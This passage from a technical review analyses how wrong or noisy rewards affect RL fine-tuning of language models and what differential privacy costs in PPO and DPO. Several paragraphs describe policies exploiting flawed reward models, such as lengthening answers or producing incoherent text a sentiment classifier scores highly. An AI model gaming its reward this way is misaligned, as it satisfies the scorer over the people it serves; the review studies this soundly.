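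Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, they randomly decided whether to invert all the test results for all 16 responses. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was within 1 point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. A run's best score fell from 0.900 with clean tests to 0.817 at a 40% error rate and 0.599 at 50%.

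Those runs used three to six seeds per setting, more than most work in this area, but the estimates are still imprecise. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues explicitly do not claim a general tolerance threshold.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that tolerance of wrong labels varied with the model and the subject. In sets of about 2,000 problems, they replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models performed nearly as well as they did with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models got worse on those subjects once 50% of labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

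### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing against different baselines. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that Qwen keeps improving on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the gap from clean training. Both can be true of the same run. With 70% of labels replaced by the model's own mistakes, Yang and colleagues' model scored about 10 points above its starting point and 3 points below its score with 10% replaced.

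The type of error probably matters most. Plesner and colleagues' runs lasted about 260 steps with 48 problems each, so the policy trained on each problem about 33 times, with errors redrawn each time. At a 20% error rate, roughly four out of five of those times pushed the policy in the right direction. A wrong label pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time, so longer training reinforces the mistake.

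Inverting a whole group's rewards is also an unusually mild kind of error. If all 16 rewards flip together, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size, so at an error rate of p, each advantage averages exactly 1 − 2p times its clean value. This ignores ratio clipping and the fact that the errors didn't affect the penalty for missing code. Errors in individual responses change which responses look best and weaken GRPO's signal when most responses are right or most are wrong. At the same 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped and 0.864 when individual responses flipped. For GLM4 9B, the best scores were 0.900 and 0.866. Most of these comparisons used only one or two seeds.

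The signal depends on how the errors are distributed across groups as well as on their rates. In another set of runs, Plesner and colleagues drew the false-positive and false-negative errors separately for each group. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a group keeps its advantages 72% of the time, gets reversed advantages 2% of the time and loses all differences in reward the other 26%. The average factor is still 0.7. Flipping whole groups 15% of the time would give the same average, but with many more reversals.

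Rahman and colleagues attribute Qwen's tolerance of wrong rewards to its pretraining, which for the maths versions included a trillion extra tokens of mathematics. The Llama model fitted wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones. It often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests memorisation.

They tested this explanation by continuing the pretraining of Llama3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. With 70% of the labels wrong, this version learned substantially, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. Both versions had the same architecture, so Llama's earlier failure came from its training. Studies that use only Qwen maths models therefore probably overstate how well other models tolerate wrong rewards.

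**Training length.** Wrong labels do more damage later in training, once accuracy on the mislabelled problems falls behind, so a short run can look robust at an error rate that would hurt a longer one. With random errors, a short run can instead make the damage look worse than it is, because a slower run may catch up if it continues.

### Slower learning, worse results and collapse

The "rate, not fate" result holds only without a KL penalty. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the penalty stops the policy when A has probability 0.88. If random errors reduce A's lead in reward from 1 to 0.7, the policy stops at 0.80 instead, and further training doesn't raise it. Lowering β to 0.35 restores the probability to 0.88. In RLHF with a fixed β, random errors therefore affect final quality as well as training speed.

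Accuracy over several attempts helps to distinguish slow learning from real damage. At a 40% error rate, Plesner and colleagues' model solved fewer problems on the first attempt than the model trained with clean tests (75.6% against 81.4%), but just as many when both had 16 attempts. It could still find the solutions but had learned to favour them less, as would be expected from slow learning. Zhu and Kang's model trained only on wrong labels beat the untrained model on a single attempt, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems, a loss that longer training would be unlikely to repair.

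In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training failed most severely with labels chosen at random, such as integers between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's, and they stopped training after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed. This is puzzling, since the policy should rarely match a random label. GRPO's normalisation may contribute by giving the rare lucky matches a disproportionate effect. If one response in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group.

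Training was even less stable when Rahman and colleagues replaced the checker altogether, rewarding models either for confidence in their own output or for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The confidence reward led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the maths-specialised Qwen models. On science problems, it improved Qwen2.5-3B temporarily, but training collapsed after 500 steps as the policy moved towards producing a single output, which always matched the majority.

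An uninformative reward can still appear to work if another part of the set-up trains the model to do something useful. At a 50% error rate, Plesner and colleagues' test results contained no information about correctness on average, yet the best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Responses without a proper code block still received a penalty of 0.25, so the policy could learn to produce one. Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels did no better than a reward for formatting, which suggests a similar explanation for some of the gains in *Spurious Rewards*.

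### Can a trainer correct the rewards?

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for random errors. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The trainer has to know both error rates, and the correction amplifies noise when a + b is close to 1.

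The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It multiplies ∇ log π by b for an accepted response and by b − 1 for a rejected one. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and they average 0 for right responses and −0.7 for wrong ones. The average update is 0.7 g, and the correction doesn't divide by a small number.

Random errors leave the average direction of the gradient intact, and neither correction changes it. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward, which on average has the same effect as raising the learning rate by 43% in this example. The forward weight equals r − (1 − b), which is the reward minus a fixed baseline of 0.8, so a wrong estimate of b changes only the baseline. This explains why Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction performed almost as well when they gave it a false-negative rate between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of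 the true 0.2. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the rates.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes any shift or positive rescaling of the reward. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this step and pass the corrected values to the objective. Their method thus seems to differ from ordinary GRPO in both the correction and the normalisation, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out the normalisation.

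The corrections helped a lot in some cases. With artificial errors at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both brought maths scores close to those from clean rewards. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. It is unclear why the corrections helped so much in this test, since a single shift or rescaling can't undo errors that depend on the format.

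For real checkers, the trainer must estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 60 responses and rejects 40, and the second model overturns 3 of 10 sampled rejections. Then an estimated 12 of the 40 rejections are false negatives, and b is about 12/72, or 17%. This assumes that every accepted answer is right and that the second model makes no mistakes. Combined with the forward correction, the method raised the average score from 31.6 to 33.7 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 41.1 to 43.1 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

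Using the second model as the only judge was worse than using the original checker for all four models in the study. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell to 8.7, below its untrained score of 12.6.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels and gave it the true error rate. With half the labels wrong, neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO. On the database queries, accuracy with the forward correction was 5.1% to 16.3% lower than with training on clean labels. We would expect this from the algebra, because the trainer can't use one overall error rate to identify which labels are wrong.

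Yang and colleagues instead try to find and replace the wrong labels during training. After an initial period, their method replaces a label with the policy's own majority answer if that answer has been gaining share and is also the most common over the run so far. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were not. More than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct. The method depends on the model already being right fairly often. When 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, it brought the score back only to 25.1, about the same as before training.

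### Learned reward models

A reward model gives a score on a continuous scale, so it has no false-positive or false-negative rate. Its score can be written as the true reward plus an error e(x, y) that depends on the prompt and the response. The expected policy gradient then has two parts:

expected gradient = gradient of the average true reward + gradient of the average error

The second part moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. It generally doesn't average out, because a fixed reward model repeats its errors.

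Random mistakes by annotators mostly shrink the differences between scores. Suppose careful annotators would prefer response A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If 20% of the labels flip at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the difference shrinks to about 1.05. A still scores higher, but with the same β the policy will stay closer to the reference model. The same arithmetic applies when a developer deliberately flips labels at random to protect privacy.

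Disagreement among annotators can also reflect different tastes. If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, a reward model that accurately captures the average preference scores A higher by 0.41. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy produces A 98% of the time. The policy therefore rarely produces a response that 40% of annotators prefer, even though the reward model is accurate on average.

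**Variation between reward models.** Two reward models can score the same response differently even if they were trained on the same comparisons. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on about 50,000 preference pairs. For efficiency, the ten shared one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights. On each of four benchmark sets, the median variance of the ten scores for a response was above 3, which is a standard deviation of at least 1.7. For comparison, a score difference of 1 between two responses corresponds to a prediction that 73% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one.

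Some of that variation is harmless, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect training. But the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores also varied across the ten models, and that does matter. Fully separate reward models would probably differ more.

Banerjee and Gopalan used this disagreement to make PPO more cautious. Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the standard deviation of its scores, so the penalty for making a response more likely is larger when the reward models disagree about it. The method can also reward the policy for avoiding such responses. Suppose there are only two possible responses, which start out equally likely and have the same score but standard deviations of 2 and 1. Lowering the first one's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the average penalty −0.07β, which is a small bonus.

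In a simulation where some rewards were much more uncertain than others, the method cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering the average. The language-model test was less favourable. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 GPT-2 policies with each method, using responses of at most ten tokens, and scored them with a larger reward model.

| Policies | Average score | Variance |
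|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Variance-aware PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The cautious policies varied less but gained only a fifth as much. The method is meant to reduce the risk of ending up worse than the starting model, and these figures don't show that it did. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies would fall below 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The test used a small, old model and very short responses, so it is weak evidence about the approach in general.

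**Errors that reward models share.** Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors that differ between them. If annotators tend to favour long answers, ten reward models trained on their choices may all overrate length by similar amounts. A method based on disagreement would then treat the faulty score as reliable. Zheng, Dou and colleagues' reward model had a fault of this kind, and the policy exploited it by producing longer responses.

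Plesner and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced their Python tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The team could have known to stop at the peak only by running the real tests. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one approved more incorrect ones.

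## How is differential privacy added to PPO, and what does it cost?

Language models can memorise their training data, and RLHF data often includes users' prompts and opinions. An attacker can sometimes extract text from a trained model or work out whether a particular record was in its training set. Differential privacy limits how much the trained weights can reveal about any one record. To make PPO private, developers add noise to the gradient, shorten gradients, divide up the data and stop reusing batches. Each of the last three changes can also make the policy worse.

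### What the guarantee means

A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero, one record can't make any particular set of trained model weights more than e^ε times as likely. That factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, 55 at ε = 4 and about 3,000 at ε = 8.

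*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) translates this into a limit on an attacker who tries to tell whether a record was in the data. The share of members that the attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members wrongly identified as members, plus δ. If the attacker wrongly identifies 1% of non-members and δ is negligible, they can identify at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict this attacker, but one who wrongly identifies only 0.01% of non-members can still identify at most 30% of members. These are worst-case limits that hold even if the attacker knows every other record, so real attackers may identify far fewer members.

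δ should be well below 1/n for a dataset of n records. A program that simply published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) lists the rules for combining private steps. Anything computed from a private result, without going back to the data, is equally private (post-processing). If several private algorithms use the same data, their values of ε add up. If they use separate data, the overall ε is the largest individual ε.

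Developers disagree about what should count as a record. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only a person's choice between two responses. They argue that the text is often public or written by a model, so protecting it adds noise for no benefit. Cho and Sun protect the prompt, the responses and the choice together, because a prompt can identify its writer, such as a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Both guarantees cover one record rather than one person, so someone who contributed ten records, each with ε = 1, would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 10.

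### DP-SGD step by step

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, each step works as follows:

1. Put each of the n records into the batch independently, with probability q.
2. Compute each record's gradient gᵢ separately and multiply it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), so that none is longer than C.
3. Add up these gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by qn, the expected batch size.
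4. Give the result to an ordinary optimiser, which updates the weights.

Removing one record changes the sum in step 3 by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. This maximum change and the noise both scale with C, so C doesn't affect ε, but it does affect learning. Suppose two records have gradients of +3 and −1 along the same direction, which average +1. Clipping them to C = 1 gives +1 and −1, which cancel out. Raising C reduces this bias but adds more noise.

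Private training adds noise for every trainable weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trainable weights. This is one reason why private training often uses LoRA. On the smallest GPT-2 model, a typical LoRA set-up trains about 150,000 weights instead of 124 million, which makes the noise vector about 29 times shorter.

The developer also has to calculate ε for the whole run. Software called a privacy accountant does this from q, σ, the number of steps and the chosen δ. Random sampling greatly reduces ε, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling, because a record that isn't in the batch has no effect on that step's gradient. If a step has ε = 1 for a record that is certain to be in the batch, a 1% chance of inclusion reduces this to about 0.017.

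A tighter bound on the total ε also helps. Adding up 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each gives 10, but a standard tighter bound gives about 1.6 if δ rises by 10⁻⁵. Developers usually choose ε and the number of steps first, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the target. Zhao and colleagues note that the reported ε normally covers only the final run, not the trial runs used to choose settings.

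PPO's ratio clipping can't replace the gradient clipping in step 2. Cho and Sun explain that ratio clipping acts on the probability ratio in the objective, while the gradient of a response's log-probability has no general upper limit. Ratio clipping also has no effect at the first step on a batch, however large a record's gradient is.

Differential privacy can also conflict with techniques that stabilise PPO. Its guarantee requires each record's clipped gradient to depend only on that record and the current weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that normalising rewards or advantages across a batch breaks this rule, because one record then changes the gradients of all the others. PPO-max, which normalises rewards by their past mean and variance, would have the same problem unless those statistics were private too.

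### The first private PPO for language models

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made the whole RLHF process private. They split the private data into three separate sets, one for fine-tuning the model on example answers, one for training the reward model, and one for PPO prompts. Each stage used DP-SGD's clipping and noise, with the same ε and δ. Because no record appears in more than one set, the final policy has the same ε as a single stage.

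The drawbacks are that each stage gets less data and that the guarantee assumes nobody contributes to more than one set. If one person's data appeared in all three, ε would rise from 4 to 12 by simple addition.

PPO's noise doesn't protect the preference data used to train the reward model, so the reward model has to be made private separately. The noise is large enough to hide only one prompt, which affects one gradient in a batch. A preference record affects the reward model, and through it the score of every response. Removing that record could change all 256 gradients in a group, which would shift their sum by up to 512C instead of C. Subsampling doesn't help, because the record influences every batch. PPO can use a private reward model as though it were public. Wu and colleagues leave open whether another method could work with a non-private reward model.

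The critic may make gradient clipping more harmful. In Wu and colleagues' pseudocode, the policy and the critic share most of a network, and the trainer adds their losses together before computing the gradient. Suppose that, for one record, the critic's part of the gradient has length 10 and the policy's part has length 1, at right angles to it. Clipping the combined gradient to length C = 1 shrinks the policy's part to about 0.1. The critic's errors could therefore weaken the signal the policy learns from, although the paper doesn't test this.

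Wu and colleagues made one pass over each batch instead of their software library's default of four, because later passes reuse the same records and don't get the usual privacy benefit from subsampling. A correct calculation for multiple passes would combine the privacy loss from all of them before applying the amplification from subsampling. Wu and colleagues also used larger batches to keep the total number of updates similar.

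The probability ratios can still move away from 1 during a single pass, because the policy is updated many times. In the film-review experiment below, each batch of 4,096 responses was split into groups of 256, so there were 16 updates before the policy generated new responses.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the restriction to one pass lowered the reward, using the smallest GPT-2 at ε = 4 and three random seeds per setting. The average reward, with 95% confidence intervals, was 2.74 ± 0.27 with one pass, 2.72 ± 0.14 with two, 2.73 ± 0.05 with four and 2.64 ± 0.81 with eight. The restriction therefore seems to lower the reward little, if at all, in this setting. The wide interval at eight passes could be a sign of instability, but three runs are too few to tell. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated ε for the extra passes. If they kept the noise the same, those runs had a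 weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 4.

Even with one pass, the privacy accounting may be slightly off because it assumes random sampling, while the PPO pseudocode takes batches out of the dataset in turn and then splits them. If the code did the same, the reported values of ε are approximate.

### Results on film reviews

In the first experiment, the policy continued film reviews from the IMDb dataset, given their openings, and a public sentiment classifier gave higher rewards to more positive text. The experiment used no human feedback, and the reward didn't need to be private. The table shows average rewards with 95% confidence intervals over three seeds, with δ set to 1 divided by the dataset size.

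| Model | Before fine-tuning | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.30 | 1.47 ± 0.81 | 2.35 ± 0.52 | 2.74 ± 0.27 | 2.81 ± 0.19 | 3.10 ± 0.22 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 2.39 ± 0.52 | 2.60 ± 0.43 | 2.93 ± 0.17 | 2.93 ± 0.13 | 3.45 ± 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.13 | 1.91 ± 0.42 | 3.20 ± 0.23 | 3.38 ± 0.03 | 3.32 ± 0.06 |

At ε = 4, the smallest model achieved 89% of the improvement it made without privacy. At ε = 1 it achieved 52%, though this result was much less certain. Both figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as PPO, because the table measures improvement from the pre-trained model.

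GPT-2 Large did worst at ε = 1 but best at ε = 4. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned their settings only at ε = 4. Their learning rates may have been too high for the extra noise at ε = 1, so those results may overstate how much privacy must reduce performance.

The gap between private and non-private training comes partly from noise and partly from how the data was split. The private runs used half of the training data for supervised fine-tuning and the other half for PPO, while the non-private runs used all of it for both. The private runs also needed far more computation. During PPO, they made 100 passes over their half of the data, while the non-private runs made one pass over the full set, so the private runs had to generate about 50 times as many responses.

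The reward here comes from a sentiment classifier that doesn't check whether a review makes sense, so a high reward doesn't mean good writing. Given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", the private GPT-2 Large added heart symbols and called the film great, while the smallest non-private model continued with "and I love it". Both had learned to produce text that the classifier scores as positive.

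### Results on summarisation

The second experiment used human preferences. The policy summarised Reddit posts, and the reward model learned from 179,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected. Supervised fine-tuning used another 100,000 examples, and PPO used 200,000 posts. Each cell shows the average reward before and after PPO.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
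| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

Privacy reduced PPO's gain much more here than on film reviews. At ε = 4, PPO's gain was 20% of the non-private gain for the smallest model, 25% for the medium one and 57% for the large one. At ε = 1, PPO made all three models worse than they were after supervised fine-tuning.

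That drop could come from the noise in PPO's gradients or from the private reward model, whose scores PPO optimised. At ε = 1, the reward model's training was also very noisy. Wu and colleagues measured the results with a different, non-private reward model, so a policy could have improved on its training scores while getting worse on the test scores, which would be over-optimisation of a faulty reward. All three policies trained against a reward model based on the smallest GPT-2, probably the same one at each ε, so the three drops are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be.

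PPO's gradient noise was probably lower than in the film experiment at the same ε, because limited computing power allowed only one pass over the posts. A record that appears once needs less noise per step than one that appears 100 times. Short training can explain a small gain but not a loss, because a policy that had hardly changed would score about the same as before.

One could separate the causes by running PPO without gradient noise against the private reward model, and with gradient noise against the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues report neither test. They also give no confidence intervals for summarisation, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For instance, GPT-2 Large scored higher at ε = 2 than at ε = 8, although ε = 8 adds less noise and should give better results. They suggest more tuning is needed to understand this.

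### A different optimiser

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, tested larger models and argue that private training should use AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Their optimiser, DP-AdamW, subtracts the noise's expected contribution from Adam's running average of squared gradients, so noise no longer shortens the steps. If a weight's gradient is 1 and the noise variance is 9, the average settles at 10, and subtracting 9 restores it to 1. The useful part of each step then becomes about three times larger, but so does the random part.

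They also compared PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or newly sampled responses. A public reward model scored the results on 300 prompts. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Optimiser | Method | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
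| DP-AdamW | DPO | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| DP-AdamW | PPO | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 1.78 | 1.84 |
| DP-SGD | DPO | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| DP-SGD | PPO | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.62 |

With PPO, DP-AdamW beat DP-SGD by 11% at ε = 3. AdamW also beat SGD by 14% without privacy, so the advantage probably has little to do with how DP-AdamW handles privacy noise. DP-SGD might have done much better with a higher learning rate. The listed rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every optimiser. With gradients clipped to a length of 0.1, an SGD update across all the weights has a length of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ before noise is added, while Adam can move each weight by up to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵.

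Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO consistently outperforms PPO, but the differences are small, and PPO scored slightly higher at ε = 1 with DP-AdamW. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

More seriously, the algorithm as written clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each record's gradient. One record could then reverse the clipped gradient, changing it by up to 2C. With per-record clipping and a batch of 256, one record could change the average gradient by only C/256. The method can still be private, but it needs about 512 times as much noise for the same guarantee.

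At ε = 3, the paper's formula gives a σ of about 7.2, or noise of about 0.7 on every weight, while the entire gradient has a length of at most 0.1. A model seems unlikely to learn as well under those conditions as it does without privacy. The code presumably did something else, in which case the stated privacy analysis may not apply to it.

The noise correction also looks wrong. It subtracts σ², but the added noise has variance σ²C², which is a hundred times smaller when C = 0.1. For most weights the corrected average would then be zero, so the optimiser would no longer adapt its steps to each weight.

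The paper describes its privacy accounting in two conflicting ways. It first says that the usual accounting methods don't directly apply because batches are sampled without replacement, so it adds up the privacy loss over three passes. It later says that the experiments used the moments accountant, which is one of those usual methods.

Some of the scores are odd too. Performance should not fall as ε rises, yet the scores in every row of the table drop between ε = 0 and ε = 1, and DP-SGD did better at ε = 3 than without privacy. Chen and colleagues attribute the first drop to overwhelming noise at ε = 1, but they also describe the ε = 0 model as the product of random updates, which should perform at least as badly. DP-Adam's DPO scores at ε = 3 and ε = 1 are 1.8614 and 1.4728 in the text, but 1.8534 and 1.4612 in the table.

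With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, DPO's score exceeds PPO's by either 0.0250 or 0.0254 in all 24 comparisons, which cover three optimisers and eight privacy settings. Separately trained models would not normally differ by the same amount to three or four decimal places, and the paper doesn't discuss the pattern. Until someone replicates these experiments, they are weak evidence about how much privacy reduces performance or whether DPO outperforms PPO.

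### Later private PPO results

Few later studies have added noise to PPO itself. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model privately and then applies PPO to models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues add noise to the policy update, but they use GRPO and verifiable rewards.

Cho and Sun tested a simplified private PPO as a baseline for their own method. They used Gemma-2B and 32,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training a private reward model on half of the pairs and the policy on the other half. To keep the privacy accounting manageable, they had the policy learn from the existing pairs instead of generating new responses, and used the difference between the two reward scores as the advantage. Because this setup omits the part of PPO in which the policy generates its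 own data, it provides little evidence about the feedback loops behind many collapses.

Cho and Sun then checked how often the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, where guessing would score 50%. Averaged over three seeds, the policy scored 53.0% at ε = 0.5, 52.9% at ε = 1 and 52.8% at ε = 2. Private DPO scored about 52% throughout. More noise made no visible difference, so something else may have limited learning. The test may be part of the problem, because it compares the total probabilities of responses, which tend to favour shorter ones. Cho and Sun don't report how the original model or non-private training scored on this test, so the loss due to privacy is unknown.

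In their simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, ε = 1 and a strong KL penalty (β = 2), the PPO-like method ended slightly worse than the reference policy it started from, and private DPO ended much worse. With a weaker penalty (β = 1) and ε = 2, DPO fell short of the best possible policy by 0.022, compared with 0.055 for the PPO-like method. Part of that difference is probably because the PPO-like method had to divide its data between two stages, while DPO used all of it.

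## Does privacy noise make training collapse or only slow it?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, private PPO at ε = 1 made all three summarisation models worse, and rewards on the film-review task varied widely between seeds. The noise may have damaged the policies, or it may only have slowed their learning while a poor reward model pushed their training in the wrong direction. Later experiments, most outside RLHF, distinguish better between these explanations. They mostly suggest that noise slows learning, but the models were small and the runs short.

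### How large is the noise?

With d trained weights and a batch of B records, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the averaged gradient has a length of about σC√d/B. The averaged signal can't be longer than C, and it reaches C only if every record's gradient is at least that long and they all point the same way. So

noise length / largest possible signal ≈ σ√d / B

C cancels out, so changing the clipping norm doesn't improve this ratio. The table gives its value for three sets of trained weights.

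| Trained weights | B = 256 | B = 1,024 | B = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147,000 (LoRA on the smallest GPT-2) | 1.5σ | 0.37σ | 0.09σ |
| 4.6 million (LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model) | 8.4σ | 2.1σ | 0.52σ |
| 124 million (all of the smallest GPT-2) | 43σ | 11σ | 2.7σ |

LoRA lowers the ratio by reducing d, and large batches lower it by spreading the same amount of noise over more records. At a fixed σ, quadrupling the batch cuts the length of the privacy noise to a quarter but only halves the sampling error. A larger batch also makes each record more likely to be included, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. In one of Zhao and colleagues' set-ups, going from 128 to 512 prompts per step raised σ from 0.48 to 0.70, but the ratio still fell from 8.1 to 2.9.

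Learning is still possible when the noise-to-signal ratio is far above 1, because the noise spreads evenly over all d directions and only about σC/B of it lies along the gradient. With σ = 1 and B = 256, that is 1/256 of a signal of norm C. The rest moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient, which lowers reward only where the objective curves.

The earlier inequality for plain gradient steps gives the worst case. Privacy noise adds d(σC/B)² to the variance V/B. If the clipped gradient has length C and there is no other noise, the best learning rate is 1/(1 + r²) of the noise-free one, where r is the ratio in the table. With σ = 1 and B = 256, that is about a third for LoRA on GPT-2 and about 1/1,900 for all of GPT-2's weights. This assumes that the objective curves equally sharply in every direction. If only a few thousand directions matter, noise in the others does almost no harm.

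### Gradient clipping as a trust region

Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, argue that gradient clipping can act as a trust region because it limits the size of each update. They calculate how small the clipping norm, S, must be for a noisy update to stay inside the region. They write z for the noise multiplier and β for the probability that the update leaves the region (not the weight of the KL penalty).

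Their update is Δ = η(ḡ + ξ). Here ḡ is the gradient after clipping to length S, and ξ is noise with standard deviation zS on each of the d weights. The trust region contains every update with ½‖Δ‖² ≤ α. Since the noise has mean zero,

average of ½‖Δ‖² = (η²/2)(‖ḡ‖² + z²S²d) ≤ (η²S²/2)(1 + z²d)

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds α with a probability of at most its average divided by α. Setting that probability to β and solving for S gives

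S ≤ (1/η) √( 2αβ / (1 + z²d) )

With z = 1 and 147,000 weights, S has to be about 383 times smaller than it would be without noise. Averaging over B records divides the noise by B, so z²d becomes z²d/B², the square of the ratio in the table above. With B = 256, S has to be only 1.8 times smaller.

Markov's inequality gives a very conservative bound here, because the length of a noise vector hardly varies when d is large. Rio and colleagues also give an exact version of the bound, which allows an S about 4.5 times larger for a 5% failure probability and many weights.

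Both versions treat all directions in weight space alike. A third version instead limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, using the earlier approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ with the Fisher information matrix F. The bound becomes

S ≤ (1/η) √( 2αβ / (f_max + z² · tr F) )

where f_max is F's largest eigenvalue and tr F is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Suppose the policy has a sensitivity of 1 in 100 directions and no sensitivity in the other 146,900. With z = 1, the noise term is then 100 instead of 147,000, and S can be about 38 times larger. The difficulty is that F depends on private data, so a trainer would have to estimate it privately as well.

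These bounds limit the length of an update but not its direction. A small enough S always satisfies them, but only because the policy then barely moves. A trainer who follows them accepts slower learning to reduce the risk of collapse. The bounds also apply to one update at a time, so they don't rule out harmful drift over many updates.

### Results on control tasks

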